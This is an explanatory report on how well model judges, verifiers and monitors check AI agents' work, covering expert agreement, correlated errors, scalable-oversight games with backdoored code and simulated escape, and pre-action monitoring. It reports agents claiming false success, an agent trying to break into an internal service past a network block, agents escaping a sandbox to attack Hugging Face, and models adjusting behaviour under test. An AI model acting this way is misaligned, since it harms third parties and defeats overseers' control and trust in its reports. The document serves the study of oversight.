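In the table, agreement is highest on WorkArena++, where kappa is lowest. Most runs there failed, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the experts 85% of the time. Low precision can also be misleading when most runs fail. The judge passed only a small share of the failed runs on WorkArena++, but so many runs had failed that this small share still made up over a third of the runs it passed.

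Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one agent's runs on WebArena, and the two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. The GPT-4o judge's agreement rate across all four agents was clearly lower, at 81%. These results come from early 2025 models, and later judges may do better.

The studies that measured both kinds of agreement can now be compared:

| Work judged | Measure | Judge and expert | Two experts |
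|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval documents | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| MKA criteria | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| HealthBench criteria (52 cases) | Macro F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Business questions | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| WebArena runs | Agreement | about 81% | 89.3% |

The judge falls a little short of the experts in every row except HealthBench's original study, which found them about equal. The results are close to human level, but experts range from near-unanimity to disagreeing with each other on almost a third of comparisons, so being close to human level isn't always enough to justify accepting work that no person has read.

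### Judges against coded checks

Ordinary code can agree with people more often than a model judge does. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared coded checks and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 finished desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and the model judge matched it on 95 (79%).

The judge worked mainly from screenshots, where important mistakes can be hard to see. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen looks almost right, but a program that reads the file finds the error immediately.

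Part of this advantage comes from how Wei and colleagues chose and prepared the tasks. They left out 17 tasks with requirements that code could not check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right boxes. They also debugged the coded checks, which had previously agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only six points more than the judge. To find the faults, the team ran both the checks and a model judge on practice tasks and investigated where they disagreed. The coded check was wrong in 76 of the 159 practice tasks with a disagreement. These figures come without a measure of how often two people agree, so they can't show whether the judge was near human level.

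AgentRewardBench found that coded checks have the opposite weakness, rejecting many successful runs. Its benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Having a judge recheck the runs that a strict rule rejects might recover some of the successful ones, but it would also let in any failed runs that the judge wrongly accepted.

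TimeSage-EV shows how much the type of question matters even within the same reports. One person labelled each of 300 outputs, and the judge's agreement with them was:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report include the required facts? | 94.5% | 0.88 |
| Do the sources support its claims? | 98.4% | 0.92 |
| Is it well written? | 76.0% | 0.67 |

The 98.4% agreement is less impressive than it seems, because the kappa implies that chance alone would give about 81%. Only one person rated each output, so we can't tell whether the judge did as well on writing quality as a second person would have, or much worse. All the outputs came from a single model, GPT-5.4. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that some questions of quality are hard for model judges even when people can answer them.

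### Longer records and longer checklists

Longer work gives a judge more to read and more requirements to check. In OpenComputer, the judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items but on only 79% of whole tasks, which have about seven items each. If its errors had been independent, it would have got every item right on only about 57% of tasks. A week-long project could have hundreds of requirements, and a judge that is right about each one 92% of the time would have little chance of getting them all right.

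The record can also be too long to read in full. Wei and colleagues' judge first uses the list of actions to pick the steps most likely to contain evidence, then looks at the screenshots from those steps. It can request more, but it may not detect that it has missed something. It did particularly badly with terminal work, where the important message may have scrolled off the screen.

More evidence does not always help a model judge. Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini a screenshot of the final page, a text description of the page's structure, or both. Precision was slightly lower with both (62.1%) than with the screenshot alone (64.5%).

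WorkArena++ combines the basic WorkArena tasks into longer ones, so it gives a hint of how a judge behaves on more complicated tasks. The GPT-4o judge's precision fell from 94.6% on the basic tasks to 63.0% on WorkArena++. Much of that drop may reflect the agents failing more often. But the judge also rejected 44% of the successful WorkArena++ runs, which more frequent failures can't explain. This suggests that it often missed evidence of success, though the figure is based on only about 50 successful runs. None of these studies varied only the length of the record while keeping the task the same, which would show whether length itself makes judges less accurate.

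### Known biases

Some judges favour whichever of two answers comes first. Developers can detect this position bias by swapping the order and asking again. If the judge then picks the other answer, its choice depended on the order, and developers can count the pair as a tie. GDPval's grader is open to this bias because it compares pairs, while MKA's judge is not, because it marks one document at a time.

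Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer work whether or not it is better. It becomes worse when an agent trains against the judge, as happened with the Qwen Team's web pages. A longer answer may deserve a higher mark because it covers more, so a fair test for length bias has to lengthen answers with text that contributes nothing.

Model judges may also favour work by their own model or related models. GDPval's GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by strong OpenAI models. Part of this drop occurs because experts also disagree more with each other about strong models' work. But the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with each other when it judged other companies' models, which is consistent with favouritism towards OpenAI's.

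Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge so that Google's models would have no advantage, and they see no sign of bias towards OpenAI because its GPT-6 Astra came last. That argument is weak, since Astra might have done even worse with a neutral judge. Marking the same work again with another company's judge would be a better test, and JHealthBench-L does so whenever a judge and a tested model come from the same developer.

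AgentRewardBench's figures allow a direct check for one judge. The gaps below are the GPT-4o judge's estimate of each agent's success rate on WebArena minus the experts' estimate:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | +9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | +5.2 |

The judge overrated every agent, but it did not overrate its own model any more than it overrated Claude. It ranked Qwen's agent above GPT-4o's, while the experts ranked GPT-4o's higher. Someone relying on this judge would have chosen the worse agent, so MedPsy's finding that rankings stay the same when the judge changes does not hold everywhere.

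Persuasive wording may have contributed to Qwen's high marks. When asked to open the item in the second row and second column of a page, Qwen's agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and declared success, and the judge repeated this claim in its reasoning. Lù and colleagues describe these as common types of error but do not count how often they occur. Hiding the agent's explanations from the judge would remove this influence, but also clues about what the agent was trying to do.

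### When experts disagree or are wrong

Replacing unusually harsh or lenient experts would barely reduce disagreement, at least among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones.

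Physicians' odds of disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that a question is open. Fuller descriptions of each case should therefore help both experts and judges to agree, but probably not by much, since missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

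The choice of experts can also change the standard a judge has to meet. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 shared decisions. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, who are still in training, while the other had only more senior doctors. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. A judge calibrated on residents' labels may learn to reproduce their mistakes.

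Agreement is least informative when experts make the same mistake. Suppose every expert overlooks a hidden fault that affects 10% of documents and judges everything else correctly. The experts would agree perfectly with each other, and a model judge that also missed the fault would appear to have reached human level. A judge that found it would agree with them only 90% of the time and look worse. MKA's experts agreed almost unanimously, which shows that its criteria are clear but not that they cover everything a client would care about.

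Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors into the work, so that they already know the right verdict. When the outcome of the work later becomes known, they can also compare the judge's verdict with that outcome. Both methods can reveal correlated errors between judges and experts, which measuring their agreement cannot.

Disagreement between experts also limits what an organisation can prove about a judge. If each HealthBench criterion has one correct verdict and two physicians disagree in 22% of cases, their error rates must average at least 11%. Comparing a judge with one physician therefore can't establish that the judge's error rate is below 5%, even if it is. The organisation would need either to have several physicians review each case, which multiplies the human work the judge was supposed to save, or to use the judge only for questions on which experts rarely disagree.

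## Verifiers that investigate, and how they scale with the agent

A model judge that only reads a report cannot detect that a figure came from an outdated draft if the final version is in another file. A verifier that investigates can open both files and compare them.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested such a verifier on professional work that mostly has no test suite, such as financial memos, legal answers and spreadsheets. The same model does the work and checks it, without seeing the reference answers or the rubric. A company whose agent already runs on the best available model is in this position, because it has no stronger model to do the checking.

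### How VeriHarness checks work

The model first attempts the task ten times. VeriHarness then gives the verifier all ten results, the record of each attempt and the original source files, along with tools for searching files and running code. The checks run in separate conversations with the model, so that one line of investigation doesn't distract from another.

In the first conversation, the verifier looks for where the attempts differ and chooses the check that would best distinguish between the competing answers. In the paper's example, three attempts to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report produce two answers of 100 million and one of 120 million. The verifier traces each figure to its source and finds that the 100 million comes from a draft that the final report replaced.

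In the second conversation, the verifier challenges what the attempts agree on. There are no rival answers to compare, so it first has to think of ways the shared answer could be wrong. All three attempts state the revenue in dollars, but the source file gives it in euros. The verifier also checks the results against the task description to find requirements that every attempt missed.

In a third, fresh conversation, the verifier receives both sets of findings. It picks the attempt with the fewest serious faults, then lists and makes the corrections that the evidence supports. The final report gives 120 million euros, an answer that none of the attempts contained. It comes with a record of the checks, which marks any points the evidence could not settle.

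The verifier also has a library of 18 skills. Each is a short text, sometimes with a script, that describes the errors a certain kind of document tends to have and how to check for those errors. One check is whether a growth rate in a spreadsheet covers the years in its label. The skills contain no answers to particular tasks, so the verifier can reuse them.

### Why a majority vote can preserve an error

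In the revenue example, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong figure and the wrong currency. Zhang and colleagues measured how common such cases are on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks from banking, law and consulting. They compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,692 individual points, such as a figure or a legal conclusion:

| | All ten attempts agreed | The attempts differed |
|---|---|---|
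| Number of points | 917 | 775 |
| Most common answer was right | 66% | 47% |
| At least one attempt was right | 66% | 74% |

Voting on every point would give the right answer about 57% of the time. Always picking the right answer when at least one of the ten attempts had it would raise that to about 70%. On the other 30% of points, none of the attempts was right, so choosing between them could not help.

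All ten attempts gave the same wrong answer on about 18% of the points. If the attempts were independent and each was wrong 40% of the time, all ten would be wrong on only about one point in 10,000. Attempts by the same model are far from independent, because a model that misreads an instruction once will often misread it the same way again.

### Gains and cost

Zhang and colleagues used five benchmarks, which also covered code, office files, business spreadsheets and tasks from 35 white-collar occupations. They compared VeriHarness with several other ways of choosing among the same ten attempts. One was the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which compares attempts in pairs, criterion by criterion, and repeats each comparison. These are the average scores:

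| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Verifier with the same tools but no set procedure or skills | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt, chosen with the grader's help | 62.7 | 63.1 |

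Tools alone produced about half of VeriHarness's gain from choosing among the ten attempts, and the procedure and skills produced the rest. The total gain was less than a third of what a perfect choice would have achieved.

Language models grade much of this work, which makes the scores less certain. On one benchmark, the grader is Claude Opus 4.8 itself, so the agent, the verifier and the grader could all make the same mistake. SpreadsheetBench 2 avoids this problem by comparing each workbook with a reference, cell by cell. Choosing and correcting raised scores on that benchmark by 4.9 points with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude, less than the average gains of 6.2 and 6.4 (all calculated before rounding).

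Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and both choosing and correcting an attempt cost about three times as much. Without the discount for text that the model rereads, choosing would have cost $5.40 and $13.06. Producing the attempts costs more than checking them. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for each set of ten. The whole process therefore costs more than ten times as much as running the agent once.

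VeriHarness improves the work but doesn't determine whether it is good enough to accept. With corrections, Claude's success rate on APEX-Agents rose from 35.8% to 47.5%, so more than half of the delivered work still failed. An organisation that tolerates errors in 5% of accepted work would need to know which results to trust. Zhang and colleagues leave the task of producing a reliable score for each result to future work.

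### Errors that every attempt shares

Challenging shared answers helped less than settling disagreements. With Claude, settling disagreements alone raised the average score from 49.6 to 54.3, while challenging shared answers alone raised it to 52.6. The challenges did no visible harm, since the verifier never rejected a claim that every attempt had right.

But the verifier missed many shared errors because it tended to stop checking at the same point as the attempts. In about 70% of the shared errors it left uncorrected on APEX-Agents, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, but the mistake came in a later step.

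Zhang and colleagues then let the model study its failures on practice tasks and write new skills. Adding these to the human-written library raised scores on unseen tasks by 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2. A library the model built from scratch also beat the human-written one. On both benchmarks, in separate runs, the model added an instruction not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the attempts.

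This way of improving a verifier fits the Qwen Team's view that developers must keep rebuilding their checks. It still depends on a grader that can identify which practice results were wrong, so someone has to supply correct answers or a rubric for each new kind of work.

### Two verifiers with the same blind spot

An organisation might instead add a second verifier and accept only work that both pass. Suppose each verifier passes 10% of wrong work. If their mistakes are independent, both pass only 1% of it (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail on the same items, the second verifier catches nothing that the first missed, and 10% still gets through. The general formula is:

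P(both pass wrong work) = f² + ρf(1 − f)

Here f is the false acceptance rate of each verifier and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark on which a judge has to pick the better answer. Picking an answer is different from accepting finished work, but their figures give an idea of what a second check might be worth:

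| Pair of verifiers | Correlation | Wrong work that both pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Leading model and small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 10.0% |

The three leading models were right 92% of the time on average, but any two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A majority vote of the three was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with about 98% if their mistakes had been independent.

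Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models (n = 3, ρ = 0.56) are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.8 (1 divided by 0.56). Ten judgments from five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, had a lower correlation of about 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

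Using a second verifier from another company doesn't solve the problem. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation, but the weak models' votes can make the group less accurate. A group of six leading and five open-weight models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right on only 91.5% of pairs, less than the three leading models achieved by themselves. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed group did best.

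Some of these shared mistakes may actually be errors in the benchmark. If the official answer to an item is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. If 3% of the official answers were wrong and two judges independently made real mistakes on 5% of items, their measured correlation would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong official answers had little effect for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong answers in the benchmark would hardly matter. Such errors could matter a lot for judges that are right 92% of the time.

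### Do better models make more of the same mistakes?

Two earlier studies covered many more models and found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random wrong answers. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

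Kim and colleagues then used each model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers they shared. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A verifier that falls behind its agent could therefore start rejecting the agent's best work.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. It subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

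Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge graded a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

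Both studies use questions with fixed answers, so they do not show how similar the models' mistakes would be over a week of work. Errors in the answer keys could also explain part of the trend. Goel and colleagues add that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

Different kinds of judge can share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning effort. Disagreement among the human raters and unwritten scoring conventions may account for some of this overlap.

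For an organisation that uses agents, the most important correlation is between the agent's errors and its verifier's. A false acceptance rate measured on one agent's mistakes may understate the rate for another agent whose reasoning is closer to the verifier's, so the organisation has to measure it on the mistakes of the agent it uses. Catalini and colleagues warn about AI that checks AI partly because the two can share failures in this way.

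### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. Each model got a rating for each role, like a chess player's Elo rating. The formula for the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

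Here A is the agent's rating in the game and O is the overseer's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

Skill in a game can grow faster or slower than general ability, so Engels and colleagues also related each game rating to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then predicted how well oversight would work if the agent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

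| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden Mafia player | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | Agent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

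The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

All four figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each would both succeed 49% of the time. The predictions use whatever number of steps gives the best result, which is sometimes one.

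Under the formula, if both roles gain equally from general ability, an overseer that improves as fast as the agent keeps the same chance of success. Even when the gap in general ability stays the same, oversight gets worse if the agent's role gains more, as in Backdoor Code, and better if the overseer's role does. The design of the check can therefore matter as much as the strength of the model doing the checking.

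The details of Backdoor Code are more reassuring than its 10% figure. Stronger models won more often because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The 10% is a prediction from lines fitted to the results, and nobody has tested it by running such a chain.

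Real work differs from these games in ways that could make oversight easier or harder. Agents at work mostly make honest mistakes, while the models in these games had instructions to deceive or escape. A real verifier can also run tests and read source files. But a weeks-long project has many more places for a mistake than a short program, and the backdoors in the study were often obvious to people. The 400-point figures are most relevant to an organisation that doesn't trust its strongest model and must rely on a much weaker one. When a model checks its own work, as in VeriHarness, there is no gap in general ability.

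### Verifier accuracy by model generation and task length

There seems to be no verification counterpart to METR's time-horizon series. Such a series would show the longest work each new model could check at a given error rate. A few measurements from 2026 cover parts of this.

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models judge the quality of software requirements. The median accuracy of Claude models rose from 65% for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 to 74% for Opus 4.7. Newer GPT models were not consistently better than older ones, and a model that improved on one measure sometimes got worse on another.

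Odds allow a rough comparison between this improvement and the growth in time horizons. The rise from 65% to 74% multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.5. On the example curve used earlier for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.6. Claude's checking therefore improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 by an amount equivalent to about one doubling of the time horizon, while its actual time horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone. This suggests that checking improved more slowly, but it compares a single kind of judgment with METR's much broader set of tasks.

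Newer judges also seem harder to mislead. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked models to state how confident they were that a claim matched its source. Older models lost accuracy when the prompt asked for their confidence or made them go through a debate first. Leading models released since mid-2025 lost almost none, and later Claude models became more accurate after the debate.

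Verifiers still do worse on longer tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight judges on recorded computer tasks. Beyond 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and their false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which were often not enough to confirm that an agent had completed a long task. A judge that could look through the whole record might do better.

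*AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to judge each step of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower at judging steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error. Leading models generally handled long records better than small models did, so further progress in models may reduce the effect of length without removing it.

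Some improvement comes from a verifier's design rather than from a new model, so comparing only model generations would miss it. Rosset and colleagues raised their verifier's agreement with people by redesigning it repeatedly, although it agreed with people less on how an agent worked than on whether the agent succeeded.

Researchers could build the missing series by inserting known errors into finished work of various lengths. For each new model, they could find the length beyond which the model approves more than 5% of the faulty work. They would soon run short of long tasks, as METR has, and they would have to make the inserted errors resemble those that agents make on their own.

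### More computing and better evidence

One advantage verifiers have over agents is that recognising a right answer can be easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models can verify a fact after seeing less training data about it than they need to state it. With more data, the two abilities converge. The advantage is therefore greatest for facts the model has barely learned, where an agent is also likely to make mistakes.

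Specialised training can also make a small model a good verifier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on annotated failures. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate was 90.2%. The rate was 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81.8% with one attempt. Scout's lead was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, probably because most of its training came from terminal work. Even on Terminal-Bench, about one in ten of the results it chose was wrong, which is too many for a tolerance of 5%.

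Verifiers can also use more computing power than the agent did, but extra reasoning alone has limited value. In OSReward, extra reasoning improved the weakest judge by 2.8 percentage points and the strongest by only 0.4. In *The Future of Facts*, it made OpenAI's models accept more true statements and more false ones. With Gemini, using VeriHarness to choose among attempts produced about twice the gain of LLM-as-a-Verifier, at a tenth of the cost. VeriHarness used its computing power to open files and recalculate figures, while LLM-as-a-Verifier repeatedly compared the attempts.

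Evidence from outside the model is probably the best protection against shared mistakes. Two models may both assume that a company reports in dollars, but a file showing amounts in euros can correct them both. They can still misunderstand the question in the same way or never open the file.

A verifier also needs the agent to leave evidence behind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, most of them in computing. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Where only the code is available, a verifier has to run the experiment again to check the result, and might get different numbers even if the original claim was honest.

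## Monitoring how the work was done

A verifier that opens files and recalculates figures can confirm that a result is right, but the agent may still have done something unacceptable to get it. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents, although its environment blocked the internet. It tried to break into an internal software service to get a connection but failed, according to OpenAI's technical report on a later, more serious incident. If it had succeeded, the agent could have returned a correct spreadsheet, and checking the cells would not have revealed the break-in.

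Oversight coverage therefore has two parts, each a share of work that an organisation can judge without human review, within its tolerance for errors. Coverage of results is the share whose result it can accept or reject, and coverage of behaviour is the share for which it can decide whether the agent stayed within its permissions. Suppose an organisation can use automated checks to judge the result of 90 runs out of 100 and the agent's behaviour in 60. It can then judge both in 50 to 60 runs, depending on the overlap, which leaves 40 to 50 for a person to review.

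The two kinds of check also differ in timing. A wrong report usually causes no harm until someone relies on it, so a verifier can wait for the agent to finish. An agent that deletes a database causes harm during the run, so a monitor has to block the action or notice it soon enough to limit the damage.

### What a monitor can read

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides the evidence a monitor can read into four kinds. The most direct is the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. The purpose of an action can be unclear, since an agent might open a password file to repair a login page or to steal the passwords.

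An agent's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task, often explains the purpose of its actions. OpenAI monitors this text as well as the actions, and aims not to put strong training pressure on the text, because monitoring depends on it staying informative and legible.

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. A small classifier called a probe can check them for patterns that tend to accompany behaviour such as deception.

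The fourth kind is messages between agents. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* takes these figures from METR's investigation. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately could miss a plan spread across hundreds of agents.

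AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations, and reviewed the literature. It judges that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. But it identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and thinks newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. Current methods rely on models that reason in text, have limited ability to game evaluations, and have internal representations that people can interpret. Future models may lack these properties. Models are already recognising tests more often and adjusting their behaviour. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

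The experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally, without readable text, will replace today's models. They also disagreed about how much developers can learn from honeypots (staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave) and about whether training a model to be honest and transparent carries over to real use.

The most important disagreement for coverage is probably over whether monitoring an agent's actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing them, is enough to prevent harm. If it is, losing readable reasoning would matter much less. Two 2026 studies show how well monitors perform when they must rely mainly on what an agent did or plans to do.

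### Finding the decisions that need a person

Most steps in an agent's long run are routine, and a person only needs to see the few decisions that could change the outcome. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could find these decisions in software projects. Its benchmark has three sets of 100 cases.

In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description, and the monitor had to identify the choices in the code that the description no longer specified. In the second, they changed each program in five ways that contradicted its documentation but passed the existing tests. For example, a change might score answers by similarity of meaning instead of an exact match, which alters what the score measures.

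The third set comes from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the disputed decision and the evidence for it.

Sun and colleagues also tried reorganising the material first. For a session, a program that uses no language model groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, then sorts the groups by task. These are the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, where 1 is perfect:

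| What the monitor had to do | Original material | Reorganised material |
|---|---|---|
| Identify missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Explain changes that passed the tests | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Identify the decision a user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for that decision | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Even the best monitors cited none of the correct evidence in 39 of the 100 real sessions. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with at least one correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Reorganising the longest records raised that share to 53%. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and a week-long task would probably leave a much longer record.

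Two model judges produced the scores in the first three rows, so those scores share the weaknesses of model judges. One judge, GLM-5.2, is related to GLM-5.3, which has the highest score in the third row. The last row does not depend on a judge. The real sessions include only decisions that users noticed, but a monitor would be most valuable for the ones they overlook.

Sun and colleagues built their method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it exposed problems in five research tasks that Codex had not disclosed when it worked without the method. In one task, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused a stored response. These five chosen cases show that the method can help, but they don't provide an error rate.

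### Checking before the agent acts

A monitor that reviews an action before the agent carries it out can prevent irreversible harm. It can review planned actions one at a time or several at once. Reviewing eight together takes less computing than reviewing each separately, and the extra context might help.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this with six models as monitors. They took correct plans for two kinds of agent, one handling a shop's customer orders and one working across several apps. In each plan they replaced one action with a wrong one that the system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The monitor saw a stretch of one, two, three, five or eight actions ending with the wrong one and, separately, the same stretch of the correct plan. The two stretches differed only in the last action, so a monitor that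 rejected both had not really detected the error.

These are the rejection rates for two of the monitors on the shop's orders:

| Actions reviewed at once | Llama 3.3 70B: wrong plans | Llama 3.3 70B: correct plans | Claude Opus 4.8: wrong plans | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
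| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

As Llama reviews more actions, it rejects steadily more wrong plans but also more correct ones, and with eight actions it can barely distinguish the two. Han and colleagues measure how well a monitor discriminates by subtracting the share of correct plans it rejects from the share of wrong plans it rejects. By that measure, all six monitors did best with one or two actions, for both kinds of agent.

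Missing information explains much of the decline. A monitor reviewing eight planned actions does not have the results of the first seven, because the agent has not carried them out yet. When the researchers supplied those results from a recorded run, Llama rejected 29% of correct eight-action plans, down from 93.5%. A real monitor could not have the results in advance, and using a model to predict them recovered almost none of the loss at eight actions.

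The shop test had only 31 correct plans, so Claude's 3.2% represents one plan. In the app test, which had 200 correct plans, Claude wrongly rejected 31% of single actions. Monitors rejected a smaller share of plans that an agent had drafted, but still rejected more of them as the stretches got longer. Each wrong plan contained one inserted error, and tests with natural errors did not confirm which length works best.

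Even a low false rejection rate adds up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly stops 3.2% of correct changes and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes 50 correct changes has about an 80% chance of being stopped at least once. Reviewing only actions that are hard to undo would reduce these interruptions. Similarly, in an optional Codex mode, a second model reviews only the actions that need extra permissions.

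### How far monitoring reached in 2026

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents by reviewing sessions after they ended and sending suspicious cases to people. It paid less attention to research runs. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in that evaluation. The incident is therefore better evidence of a gap in coverage than of a failure of the methods that AISI thinks largely work.

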